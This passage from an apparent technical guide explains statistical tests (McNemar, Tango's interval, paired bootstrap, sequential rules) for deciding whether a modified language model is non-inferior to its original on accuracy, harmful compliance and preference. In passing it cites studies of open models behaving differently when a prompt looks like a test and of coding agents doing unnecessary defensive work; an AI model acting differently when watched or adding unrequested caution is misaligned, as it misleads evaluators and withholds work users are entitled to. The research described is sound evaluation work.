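In the first accuracy result, the observed rates of losses and gains were 6.5% and 5.5%. If the true loss is 2 pp, the most likely rates are 7.07% and 5.07%. These give a Z of 1.29, so the build doesn't pass. The standard error is 0.778 pp, compared with 0.774 pp for the simple method, and Tango's upper bound is 2.28 pp, compared with 2.27 pp.

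With a margin of zero, Z reduces to the difference between b and c, divided by √(b + c), which is McNemar's statistic. McNemar's test is therefore the special case of Tango's test in which the developer accepts no loss. To pass it, the developer would have to show that the modified model is better than the baseline.

In Tango's original paper, b counts the pairs on which the new treatment did better, the opposite of the convention here. Copying the formula without swapping the counts turns a loss into a gain of the same size, so a bad build would pass easily.

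### Few discordant pairs, or none

The two methods differ most on the most serious harmful requests. The original model almost never answers these, so hardly any responses can change from harmful to safe, and c is close to zero whatever the modified model does. The first three rows below are invented results for 300 such requests. The last two repeat results from the earlier table for comparison.

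| n | b | c | McNemar p-value | Simple upper bound | Tango's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | no test possible | 0 pp | 0.89 pp |
| 300 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 pp | 1.48 pp |
| 300 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.56 pp | 1.89 pp |
| 3,100 | 80 | 75 | 0.37 | 0.82 pp | 0.83 pp |
| 2,000 | 130 | 110 | 0.11 | 2.27 pp | 2.28 pp |

With a single newly harmful answer, the simple method passes the build at a 1 pp margin, but Tango's method doesn't. Suppose the build's true rise is exactly 1 pp, so it should fail. On average it gives three newly harmful answers in 300, but in about 20% of runs it gives none or only one. The simple method passes all of those runs, so it wrongly passes the build about 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Tango's method passes only the runs with none, 4.9% of the total.

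Tango's simulations show the same problem in small medical trials of 30 to 80 patients. The new treatment was worse by exactly the 10 pp margin, so every pass was an error. The simple test passed the treatment in 5.1 to 18.7% of trials, depending on the setting, and the score test in 3.6 to 5.3%. The comparison even favoured the simple test, because Tango gave that test one loss and one gain whenever a simulated trial had no discordant pairs.

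When b and c are both zero, the three methods disagree completely. The simple standard error is zero, so the upper bound is zero too, and the modified model passes at any margin even if the run had only five items. McNemar's test has nothing to work with. The program by Kübler and colleagues reports that there were no disagreements and that it can't reject equality, which a careless reader may take as good news. Only Tango's interval still depends on the number of items, as it should:

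$$\text{upper bound}=\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}\approx\frac{2.7}{n}\quad\text{for } z=1.645$$

Five items with no discordant pairs give an upper bound of 35 percentage points. Passing a 2-point margin, still with no discordant pairs, takes 133 items, and passing a 1-point margin takes 268.

Tango's interval is an approximation, and here it is slightly too narrow. If every discordant pair is a loss and the true loss is 2 pp, a run of 133 items has no discordant pairs 6.8% of the time, more than the intended 5%. The exact formula given earlier for runs with no harmful answers gives about 3/n at this error rate, which requires 149 items at 2 pp or 299 at 1 pp. The exact figure is better for the most serious requests, where c is nearly always zero. For everything else, the developer can put Tango's interval in the written plan from the start, since it requires nothing extra and agrees with the simple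 bound when there are many discordant pairs.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used McNemar's test to show the harm from running fewer experts and Tango's interval to judge their remedy, SafeStart. They also tried SafeStart with ACE, a method that decides token by token which experts to skip. At the milder of two settings, harmful compliance on OLMoE was 16.1%, compared with 15.0% for the original. This 1.1 pp rise, measured on 448 requests, did not meet the 3 pp criterion, although a 0.8 pp rise had met it in their larger test of 889 requests.

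### What the Amazon study's counts show about a margin

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon published the discordant counts behind their results, so anyone can test their builds against a margin. They ran six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total, except for the 70B model, which they ran on five benchmarks with 20,282 items. The last column below is calculated from their counts with the simple formula.

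| Modified model | b | c | Loss | McNemar p-value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 pp | below 0.00001 | 2.10 pp |
| Llama-3.1 8B, quantized cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 pp | 0.00002 | 1.10 pp |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 pp | 0.60 | 0.26 pp |
| Llama-3.3 70B, 8-bit (w8a8) | 485 | 362 | 0.61 pp | 0.00001 | 0.84 pp |
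| Llama-3.3 70B, quantized cache and attention | 453 | 395 | 0.29 pp | 0.025 | 0.52 pp |

Four of the five are significantly worse than their originals, and three of those four would pass at 2 pp. The 4-bit build of the 8B model would not pass, although its measured loss is below 2 pp and the test had more than 25,000 items. A developer who compared only the measured loss with the margin would have accepted it.

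The FP8 build changed 8.7% of the results without losing accuracy. Kübler and colleagues compare their test with a rule of thumb from earlier work that treats a discordance rate of 5% or more as a sign of damage. That rule would reject the FP8 build, although the build's upper bound of 0.26 pp is the lowest in the table.

The smallest loss in the table, 0.29 pp, supports the paper's claim that the method can detect degradations of 0.3%, but the evidence for that loss is moderate. Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways and call a build degraded if any of the three p-values is below 5%. For this build they were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Using three tests can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations. A full correction would lower the threshold to 1.7%, which none of the three p-values meets. This hardly matters for a release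 decision, because the upper bound of 0.52 pp is well within any margin discussed so far.

### Three ways to combine benchmarks

The first of the three methods, the pooled test, adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and applies McNemar's test to the totals. Every item counts equally, so the result doesn't depend on how the items are divided into benchmarks. The drawback is that large benchmarks dominate the result. In this study, MMLU-Pro supplies 48% of the items, while IFEval, a test of following instructions, supplies only 2%.

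The max drop test checks whether the modified model got worse on any single benchmark. It calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and keeps the largest value. The largest of six values will often be high by chance, so the program simulates thousands of runs in which each discordant pair is equally likely to favor either model, and counts how often the largest value is at least as high as the observed one.

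Fisher's method starts from a separate McNemar p-value for each benchmark and combines them:

$$\chi^2=-2\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i$$

If the models are equally accurate on all T benchmarks, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom, so several fairly low p-values can together produce a significant result.

Kübler and colleagues compared the three tests on simulated data with up to 20 benchmarks. The pooled test was best at detecting a small loss spread over every benchmark, and the max drop test was best at detecting a loss on only one. Fisher's method ranked second in both cases.

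The choice of test changed the result for one of the real builds. Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit weights and no other changes lost 0.11 pp overall, and the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the max drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013. The main cause was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the build failed 17 questions that the baseline passed and passed 4 that the baseline failed. This loss may be real or due to chance, since the study ran three tests on each of 13 modified models, which makes a false alarm somewhere quite likely. Either way, the loss is probably tolerable, because Tango's upper bound for GPQA alone is 1.8 pp.

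All three methods test for equality, so none of them can show that a loss is within a margin. The pooled test can be adapted to test non-inferiority by putting the total counts into the formula for the upper bound, as in the table above. The max drop test can be adapted by giving each benchmark its own margin and requiring the build to meet every one.

The 4-bit build of the 8B model shows the value of doing both. Its pooled loss of 1.73 pp nearly passes at a margin of 2 pp. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, it lost 573 items and gained 371, a net loss of 4.0 pp with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 5.0 pp. The whole interval is above 2 pp, and the result would also narrowly fail a looser margin of 5 pp for single benchmarks.

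The plan should also specify how the benchmarks are weighted. If each of the six benchmarks counted equally, the same build would have an average loss of 1.8 pp and an upper bound of 2.4 pp. The loss barely changes, but the bound rises because the small benchmarks, whose estimates are imprecise, count for more. If a build were closer to the margin, a developer who chose the weights after the run could decide whether it passed.

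### NVIDIA's comparison tool

NVIDIA has built McNemar's exact test into its evaluation software as a command called `nel compare`. The guide to the command, NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, cites the paper by Kübler and colleagues as the source of the method. The command matches the two models' results problem by problem and gives one of four verdicts:

- BLOCK: the loss is significant and larger than a threshold that the user sets.
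- WARN: the loss is significant but smaller than the threshold.
- PASS: there is no evidence of a meaningful loss.
- INCONCLUSIVE: there are too few data to detect a loss as large as the threshold.

The default threshold is 5%, and the guide suggests lowering it to 1% where a single percentage point matters. The table below uses 2% to match the margin in the invented example.

| Result | `nel compare` at 2% | Margin test at 2 pp |
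|---|---|---|
| Invented first run: loss of 1.00 pp, p = 0.11 | PASS or INCONCLUSIVE | not shown |
| Invented larger run: loss of 0.75 pp, p = 0.0004 | WARN | passes |
| Llama-3.1 8B with 4-bit weights: loss of 1.73 pp, p below 0.00001 | WARN | not shown |

The verdict on the first run depends on how the software decides whether there are enough data. The guide puts the smallest loss detectable with 80% power at about 8.8% for 100 discordant pairs and 3.9% for 500. By the same scaling, the smallest detectable loss for the first run's 240 pairs is about 5.7%. That is above even the default threshold of 5%, so by this measure the verdict would be INCONCLUSIVE.

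But the listed figures can't be losses of accuracy in percentage points. In the guide's example, a benchmark of 164 problems with 16 discordant pairs can reliably detect a rate of about 22%, yet accuracy would fall by less than 10 pp even if all 16 pairs were losses. The first run could detect a loss of about 1.9 pp, just below the 2% threshold, so a tool that compared in those units would return PASS. A user who relies on the distinction should test the installed version on known counts.

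A PASS verdict means that the run found no significant loss and was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a loss as large as the threshold. This is much better than reporting only "no significant difference", because a tiny run no longer passes, but it doesn't establish non-inferiority. With 2,000 items and a discordance rate of 12%, a build with a true loss of exactly 2 pp would show no significant loss in about 17% of runs, whereas the margin test would pass it in 5%. In the first run, the upper bound on the loss was 2.27 pp, so a 2 pp loss remains possible after a PASS.

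The default threshold of 5% gives a different answer. The upper bound of 2.27 pp rules out a loss of 5 pp, so a PASS would be correct for the first run, although the interval justifies that result and the p-value does not.

WARN is the less useful verdict for someone with a margin, because it covers builds whether or not the data show that their loss is acceptable. With the tool's strict option, WARN and INCONCLUSIVE also return the same non-success exit code, so the larger invented run would stop an automatic pipeline even though the build meets its margin.

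NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* describes `nel compare` as a way to investigate whether a loss is real and assigns release decisions to a second command, `nel gate`, which allows for losses that are significant but still within tolerance. According to NVIDIA, `nel gate` builds a 95% confidence interval for the paired difference and then checks the difference against a threshold for each benchmark. This is a non-inferiority test only if the whole interval must be within the threshold. If only the measured difference must be within it, a build whose true loss equals the threshold passes about half the time, however many problems the benchmark has.

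The pipeline in NVIDIA's *CI Regression Gate* has this weakness. It passes a build if the measured drop is no larger than the threshold, and its suggested standard setting is a 5% threshold on 100 problems.

Fixing this takes one extra line of code. The report from `nel compare` already lists the number of regressions, improvements and paired problems, which are b, c and n when each problem runs once. The developer can put these into Tango's formula and compare the upper bound with the margin, and can still use the tool's list of changed answers to find out what went wrong.

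## Using the paired bootstrap for graded scores, preferences and grouped items

McNemar's test and Tango's interval require a yes-or-no result for each answer, but many evaluations allow ties in preference judgements or grade answers on a scale, such as 7 marks out of 10. The paired bootstrap can analyse these results, and it also works when test items come in related groups. It estimates how much a result could have varied by chance by repeatedly drawing new samples from the developer's own test items.

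### The procedure

1. Keep the two models' results on each item together as a pair.
2. From the n pairs, draw n at random with replacement. Some pairs will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Recompute the difference between the models, or the preference score, on this new sample.
4. Repeat the second and third steps about 10,000 times and sort the results.
5. Compare one tail with the margin. For a score, the 5th percentile of the modified model's result minus the baseline's must be above −m. For a harm, the 95th percentile of the rise must be below m.

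Each preference comparison already covers both models and scores 1, ½ or 0. Suppose the 4-bit build in the invented example gets 410 wins, 360 ties and 430 losses in 1,200 comparisons, a preference score of 49.2%. The 5th percentile of the resampled scores is about 47.2%, just above the 47% floor, so the build passes. At an error rate of 2.5%, the bound would be 46.8% and the build would fail, which is why the developer has to fix the error rate before the run.

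The ordinary standard-error formula gives the same answer. The 1,200 scores have a standard deviation of 0.418, so the standard error is 0.418/√1,200, or 1.21 pp, and 49.17 − 1.645 × 1.21 is 47.2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated, and that is right for a simple average over unrelated prompts.

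The bootstrap is convenient for the agent study by Mitra and colleagues, which measured the share of reference actions that the agent matched. Some tasks contained more reference actions than others. In each of 20,000 resamples, they drew whole tasks and divided the total number of matched actions by the total number of reference actions in those tasks. Tasks with more reference actions therefore counted for more, as they did in the original score.

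Because the draws are random, the bound changes slightly with each run. In the preference example, it typically varies by about 0.03 pp with 10,000 resamples, much less than the 0.18 pp gap between it and the floor. One of Mitra and colleagues' comparisons was closer, with a bound of −3.11 pp against a margin of −3.18 pp. That bound would vary by about 0.04 pp even with 20,000 resamples, so another random seed could have reversed the verdict. The written plan should fix the seed, and a result this close needs more resamples.

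An analyst can also report the share of resamples that fall beyond the margin. If none of them do, the probability is small but not zero. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) marks such results with an asterisk, because they mean only that none of the 5,000 draws fell in the tail.

### Choosing what to resample

The bootstrap treats the units it draws as independent. Questions about the same passage are not independent, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Neither are turns within one task or repeated answers to one prompt. The remedy is to draw whole groups. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends grouping by whatever the benchmark's makers selected at random, such as the passage.

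Miller calculated how much this matters for the scores of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the questions in a group share | Standard error ignoring groups | Standard error with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | A mathematics problem, translated into several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 |

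DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for this grouping makes the standard error of one model's score three times as large, so the questions provide about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. Grouping often matters less for the difference between two models, because a hard passage lowers both scores, but the developer can't know this without checking.

Even weak correlation within groups can change a close result. Suppose the 1,200 preference prompts came from 400 users, three from each. If results from the same user have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 2ρ). A correlation of 0.1 would lower the bound from 47.2% to just under 47.0%, and the build would fail. Similarly, if an AI judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, the developer should average the two verdicts and count them as one comparison.

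The order of the draws also affects the width of the interval. *GraSP* (2026) compared methods for organising an agent's skills, using three runs of the same tasks. Its bootstrap draws runs first and then draws tasks separately within each run, which treats the three runs of one task as three different tasks. If the difference between two methods on a given task is stable from run to run, the resulting interval could be too narrow by a factor of up to 1.7. Drawing tasks first and keeping all the runs of each drawn task avoids this.

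Some groups are easy to overlook. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program games, has 84 tasks built on only 11 game files. Tasks that use the same file share scenes and scripts, so the paper recomputes the intervals for the whole benchmark with the file as the unit.

### Ninety runs on fifteen tasks

In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) applied a non-inferiority test to grouped data. They tested an add-on for customer-service agents that blocks a tool call when earlier failures suggest the call is invalid. The agents should complete about as many tasks with the add-on as without it, and the researchers declared a margin of 10 percentage points in the success rate in advance. They ran six variants of the experiment on the same 15 tasks, which gave 90 paired runs, and computed the intervals from 20,000 resamples.

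| Unit resampled | Change in success rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 runs, treated as independent | 0.000 | −0.089 to 0.089 |
| 15 tasks, each with all its runs | 0.000 | −0.089 to 0.100 |

The pooled result passes the declared non-inferiority rule with or without grouping. The rule depends only on the lower end of the interval, which is −0.089 in both rows and so inside the margin of −0.10. Grouping widened the interval only at the upper end, in the direction that favors the add-on. Shihab and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a sample of this size is too small to certify non-inferiority, and they present the wider interval as the correction that grouping is meant to make.

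Their other reasons are better. Four of the six variants failed when tested separately, because their intervals were wider than the margin. Two variants with the same model and configuration also changed the success rate in opposite directions, by −0.133 and +0.133, which is two tasks out of 15 each.

Having only 15 tasks also makes the pooled pass less reliable, because bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few groups. If the published intervals are 95% intervals, one based on the t distribution, which allows for the small number of tasks, would run from about −0.107 to 0.107, and the add-on would fail. With a one-sided error rate of 5%, the lower bound would be about −0.09 and the add-on would pass. The conclusion that the question is unresolved is therefore reasonable, although the published intervals don't establish it.

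The margin of 10 percentage points was also wide. In one comparison, the weaker agent completed only three of the 15 tasks without the add-on, so a loss that large would have halved its success rate. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a proper test needs 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

### What repeated answers can and cannot fix

When a model's answers vary, a developer can ask each question several times and average the results. This reduces generation noise, the part of the uncertainty that comes from which answers the model happened to give. It doesn't reduce the part that comes from which questions happened to be in the test. With K answers per item from each model, the variance of the observed loss over n items is

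$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\nu}{K}\right)$$

Here τ² is the variance across items of the true difference between the models, and ν is the combined generation noise of the two models. We can estimate both from discordance rates. If the average loss is close to zero, τ² + ν is the discordance rate between the baseline and the build when each answers every item once, and ν is roughly the discordance rate between two runs of the baseline.

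Suppose those two rates are 12% and 8%, so ν is 0.08 and τ² is 0.04. The last column assumes no true loss and a one-sided error rate of 5%.

| Items | Answers per item from each model | Standard error | Smallest margin testable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.55 pp | 3.9 pp |
| 500 | 2 | 1.26 pp | 3.1 pp |
| 500 | 10 | 0.98 pp | 2.4 pp |
| 500 | unlimited | 0.89 pp | 2.2 pp |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.49 pp | 1.2 pp |

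Five hundred items are too few for a 2 pp margin, however many times each one is repeated. Answering 500 questions ten times each takes about as much compute as answering 5,000 questions once, but the standard error is twice as large. Repeats are therefore mainly useful when new items are hard to get. *OpenGameEval* ran each model 16 times on every task, but because it had only 84 tasks, it could not reliably detect differences smaller than 9.2 pp between a typical pair of models.

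For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, which takes less compute and removes generation noise entirely. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the answers repeatable, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. A question that the model would get right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, so variation between answers to the same question becomes variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce. The invented plan tests accuracy at temperature 0, so repeats would add almost nothing, and a pass would apply only to that setting.

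*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten answers per question from each version. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by a net 2.8 pp, with 306 questions improving and 254 getting worse by more than generation noise would explain. The published figures imply that using ten answers instead of one reduced the standard error of the overall gain by less than a tenth, because most of the variation came from real changes on particular questions. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, where the answers were less consistent, the reduction was probably around 30%.

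Repeated answers were more useful for finding which questions had changed. In the Llama comparison, using a single answer at temperature 0 missed 179 of 425 reliable changes and flagged 329 questions as changed, 83 of which had not reliably changed. (Those 83 are 25% of the flagged questions and about 5% of the unchanged ones, although the abstract gives 25% as the share of unchanged questions falsely flagged.) *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) extends this approach to updates of commercial models, with 50 answers per item. A developer who reviews a build's newly harmful answers could similarly send each of those requests several more times to both models to see which changes persist.

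### A fixed benchmark or questions like it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential questions of the same kind. Evaluators often confuse the two. Their estimates can be almost identical while their uncertainties differ greatly.

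In the first invented accuracy run, the 4-bit build lost 1.00 pp on 2,000 questions. If the answers are fully repeatable, that is the exact loss on those questions, and it is below the 2 pp margin. But the upper bound on the loss for similar questions was 2.27 pp, so the build did not pass.

A non-inferiority margin normally refers to generalized accuracy, because users will ask questions that are not in the benchmark. The bootstrap then has to resample the items. If an analyst keeps the items fixed and resamples only the repeated answers, the resulting interval is for benchmark accuracy and is too narrow for generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises work by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity when a contract or industry standard sets a target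 on a named set of questions.

The developer faces the same choice for groups of questions. *Scientific Agents* (2026) used nine tasks to test whether instructions describing a scientific profession improve a model's answers. Resampling questions within each task supports a claim about those nine tasks, while resampling the tasks supports a claim about other tasks like them. The average change was −0.6 pp, with an interval from −1.2 to 0.0 pp when the tasks were the units, but nine tasks give only weak support for a claim about scientific tasks in general.

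A preference result can also apply only to the judges used or to judges in general. Resampling prompts measures how much the preference score varies with the choice of prompts, but not with the choice of judge. As *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains, some of the variance comes from particular judges favouring particular systems, and only adding more judges can reduce that part.

Suppose the 4-bit build's preference score varies between AI judges with a standard deviation of 1.5 pp. If the claim is about such judges in general, a test with one judge has a standard error of 1.9 pp instead of 1.2 pp, and the lower bound falls from 47.2% to 46.0%. Adding prompts cannot bring the standard error below 1.5 pp, but averaging four judges would halve the judges' contribution to it.

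### Where the bootstrap fails, and what to use instead

The bootstrap only resamples the observed data, so it works badly for rare events. If a build gives newly harmful answers to 1% of the most serious requests and the developer tests 100 of them, no newly harmful answer appears in 37% of such runs. When there are no discordant pairs, every resample shows a rise of zero, so the bootstrap fails in the same way as the simple upper bound. Tango's interval or the exact formula for zero events is the right choice here.

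The bootstrap can also be unreliable when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examined whether open models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 84 answers for each of 20 items. Harmful compliance was rare. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard calculation gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap over items gave 0.18. The effect kept its direction in 99.5% of the resamples, but a few resamples had almost no harmful compliance, which made the standard errors unstable. The paper treats 0.025 as its main result, but neither p-value is very reliable with 20 items and so few harmful answers.

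With few groups, the bootstrap puts the bound too close to the estimate, even when events are common. At a one-sided error rate of 5%, the distance between them should be about 45% larger with five equal groups, 11% larger with 15 and 3% larger with 50. *Scientific Agents* calls the method unstable with fewer than eight groups.

**Permutation tests** are an alternative to the bootstrap. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a study of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, ran 200 pairs of tasks three times under each of two conditions. It tested for a difference by swapping all three runs between conditions within randomly chosen pairs and counting how often the resulting difference was at least as large as the observed one. To test a margin instead, the analyst calculates each group's average loss, subtracts m, and randomly flips the signs of the results. The p-value is the share of sign patterns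 that give an average at least as low as the observed average.

This test works with few groups, but not with very few. Four groups have only 16 sign patterns, so the p-value can't be below 6.25%. Five groups can reach 3.1%, but only if all five losses are below the margin. The test also assumes that the groups' losses are spread symmetrically around the true loss. This assumption is plausible for averages over many items but not for single pass-or-fail results.

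A permutation test and a bootstrap can disagree when a result is close to the significance threshold. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), the bootstrap interval for one effect ran from −0.158 to −0.008, which excludes zero, but a sign-flipping test gave a p-value of 0.056. Neither result is a mistake, because the two methods use different reference distributions. The plan should name a single method, since an analyst who ran both could choose the more convenient result.

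**The delta method for grouped data** replaces resampling with a formula. If dᵢ is the loss on item i and d̄ is the average loss, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within each group before squaring, so a group whose items all deviate in the same direction contributes much more than one whose deviations cancel. *Beyond Point Estimates* derives this kind of standard error for paired non-inferiority tests, including tests on measures more complicated than accuracy. The groups must be independent of one another and none can dominate the sample, but items within a group can depend on one another in any way. The method gives nearly the same answer as the bootstrap when there are many groups. When there are few, the analyst should use a critical value from the t distribution instead of 1.645.

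**Mixed models** estimate a separate difficulty for each item or group along with the difference between the two AI models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) used a mixed model for each language model to test whether its accuracy differed between a base set of mathematics problems and variants of them. The analysis gave each question template its own baseline difficulty, so it did not treat answers to versions of the same template as independent. According to NIST, mixed models can give narrower intervals than simple averages but need more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

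A mixed model usually expresses differences in log-odds, so an analyst has to convert them to percentage points before comparing them with a margin. A fall of 0.1 in log-odds is a loss of about 2.5 pp for a baseline that scores 50% on every question, but only 0.9 pp for one that scores 90%. To make the conversion, the analyst uses the fitted mixed model to predict the accuracy of the baseline and the modified model over the whole range of questions, then calculates an interval for the difference.

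## Turning three results into one decision, and repeating it over successive versions

The final tests of the invented 4-bit build gave these results, each at a one-sided error rate of 5%:

| Outcome | Observed result | Confidence bound | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2,000 questions | loss of 1.00 pp | at most 2.28 pp | 2 pp | not shown |
| Harmful compliance, 3,100 requests | rise of 0.16 pp | at most 0.83 pp | 1 pp | passes |
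| Preference, 1,200 comparisons | 49.2% | at least 47.2% | 47% | passes |

The plan requires the build to pass all three tests, so the inconclusive accuracy result is enough to stop it from replacing the original.

### Why three tests need no correction

The usual correction for running several tests, which is to make each one stricter, isn't necessary here because a build is released only if it passes all three. A build that breaches a margin passes the test of that margin at most 5% of the time, so it is released at most 5% of the time. Suppose a build's true rise in harmful compliance is exactly 1 pp, while its accuracy and preference are unchanged. It passes the harm test in 5% of runs. If the tests are independent and the other two have 80% power each, it passes all three in only 3.2%. A build exactly at all three margins would pass about once in 8,000 runs.

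Requiring a build to pass all three tests makes a harmless build much more likely to be rejected, so each test needs about 93% power to give that build an 80% chance of passing them all. That figure assumes that the tests are independent, which is reasonable because they use different prompts. If the developer also sets limits on incoherent replies and on refusals of harmless requests, each of the five tests needs almost 96% power, which takes 82% more items than 80% power does.

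In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) require an update to be non-inferior on every outcome and also better on at least one. They note that some manufacturers have changed products mainly to prolong patents or to make it harder for competitors to compare themselves. The benefit of the 4-bit build is its lower cost, which none of the three tests measures, so the developer should confirm the saving separately.

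Correction for multiple tests is necessary when passing any one of them is enough for release. Suppose the developer makes five 4-bit builds, each with a true loss of exactly 2 pp, and will release any that passes the accuracy test. If the tests are independent, at least one build passes 23% of the time. Testing each build at the 1% level instead of 5% lowers this to about 5%, but takes 62% more items. Choosing the best build on the pilot items and testing only that one on new items takes fewer items.

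The same distinction applies to subgroups. A developer needs no correction for multiple testing if the build must pass in all ten of a product's languages, but does need one if they test ten languages and advertise those that passed. In the second case, a build at the margin in every language would pass in at least one about 40% of the time.

### After an inconclusive result

If the developer responds to the accuracy result by adding questions until the build passes, a bad build gets extra chances to pass. A build with a true loss of exactly 2 pp should pass 5% of the time. If the developer adds another 2,000 questions after a failure and tests all 4,000 at the same error rate, the build's chance of passing rises to 8%. With up to five batches, it is about 13%, and with up to ten, about 17%. With no limit on the number of batches, the build will almost certainly pass eventually.

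NVIDIA advises users of its comparison tool to rerun with more problems when the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE. Rerunning is riskier in a test against a margin, because it gives a bad build another chance to pass, than in the tool's own test, which is designed to detect a loss and is more likely to catch a bad build if repeated.

**A second stage planned in advance** avoids the problem by applying a stricter test at each look. With looks at 2,000 and 4,000 questions, Pocock's rule replaces the multiplier of 1.645 in the upper bound with 1.875 both times. The O'Brien–Fleming rule uses 2.37 at the first look and 1.68 at the second, leaving most of the permitted error for the second look. If the second batch repeated the first exactly, giving 260 losses and 220 gains in total, the upper bound would be 2.03 pp under Pocock's rule, which narrowly fails, and 1.92 pp under O'Brien–Fleming, which passes.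 The developer therefore has to choose the rule beforehand. Feng and colleagues also set a maximum waiting time for each proposed update, after which it can no longer be approved.

If the plan has no second stage, as in the invented example, the developer can still test a fresh sample of questions, leaving out the old ones. A second test at the 5% level would raise the overall chance of passing a build whose true loss equals the margin to almost 10%, but a second test at 1% would keep it just under 6%. If the true loss is about 1 pp, as the first run suggests, the stricter test needs about 12,000 questions for 80% power. Running both models on them would cost about $66 at the invented prices, so the difficulty is finding enough suitable questions. The developer should report both runs.

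A changed model, such as one that keeps the most sensitive parts of the network at 16 bits, is a new candidate and needs its own tests on all three outcomes, because a change that restores accuracy can still affect refusals. If the developer used questions the earlier version failed to decide what to change, they can't reuse those questions in the new final test. They should keep a record of failed builds, since each new attempt is another chance for a bad model to pass.

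The developer could also release the 4-bit build without claiming non-inferiority, offering it as a cheaper option alongside the original and reporting the 90% interval for its accuracy loss (−0.3 to 2.3 pp). Users could then decide whether the saving is worth the risk. This would not be appropriate if the harm result were inconclusive, because much of the harm falls on people who don't use the product.

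### How acceptable losses add up

Suppose a developer releases ten updates, each tested against the previous version with a margin of 1 percentage point, and each update truly loses 0.5 percentage points. With enough test items, all ten can correctly pass, even though the tenth version is 5 percentage points worse than the original.

Trial statisticians call this biocreep. Feng and colleagues, citing a 2008 paper by Thomas Fleming, describe a series of trials in which each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the latest one that passed. Each drug can be slightly less effective than the one before, so the approved treatment gradually gets worse.

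The margins in the invented example allow the same kind of decline. The original scores 8 pp higher than the smaller model that fits in the same memory, so four successive losses of 2 pp would erase its advantage. Ten updates that each add 0.5 pp of harmful compliance would raise the rate from 0.5% to 5.5%. If each of five successive versions scored 47% in preference against its predecessor, the formula for rating differences predicts that the last would score about 35% against the original.

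Feng and colleagues simulated this decline for medical software that classifies people as sick or healthy. An update could lose up to 5 points of either sensitivity or specificity if it improved the other. In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles with each proposal. In the second, the proposals improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. The table shows average final sensitivity. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

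| Version that each update was tested against | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that rose and fell |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, testing only against the last approved version let sensitivity fall by about 7 points, more than the margin was meant to allow. Testing against the original prevented this. In the second, the software soon became much better than the original, so proposals could pass a test against the original even when they were worse than the version already in use.

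The policy in the last row did well in both simulations. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period by using a stricter error rate for each test. However, it slows progress. In another simulation, where every proposal was a large improvement, average performance over the period was 1.7 points lower under this policy than when updates only had to match the last approved version.

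### Keeping a fixed baseline

For a language model, the simplest protection is to test every new version against both the original and the best version so far. The developer should replace the original as the baseline only when a later version has proved better, not merely non-inferior. They need to keep the original's weights and serving set-up in working order, because saved answers will not cover new test items.

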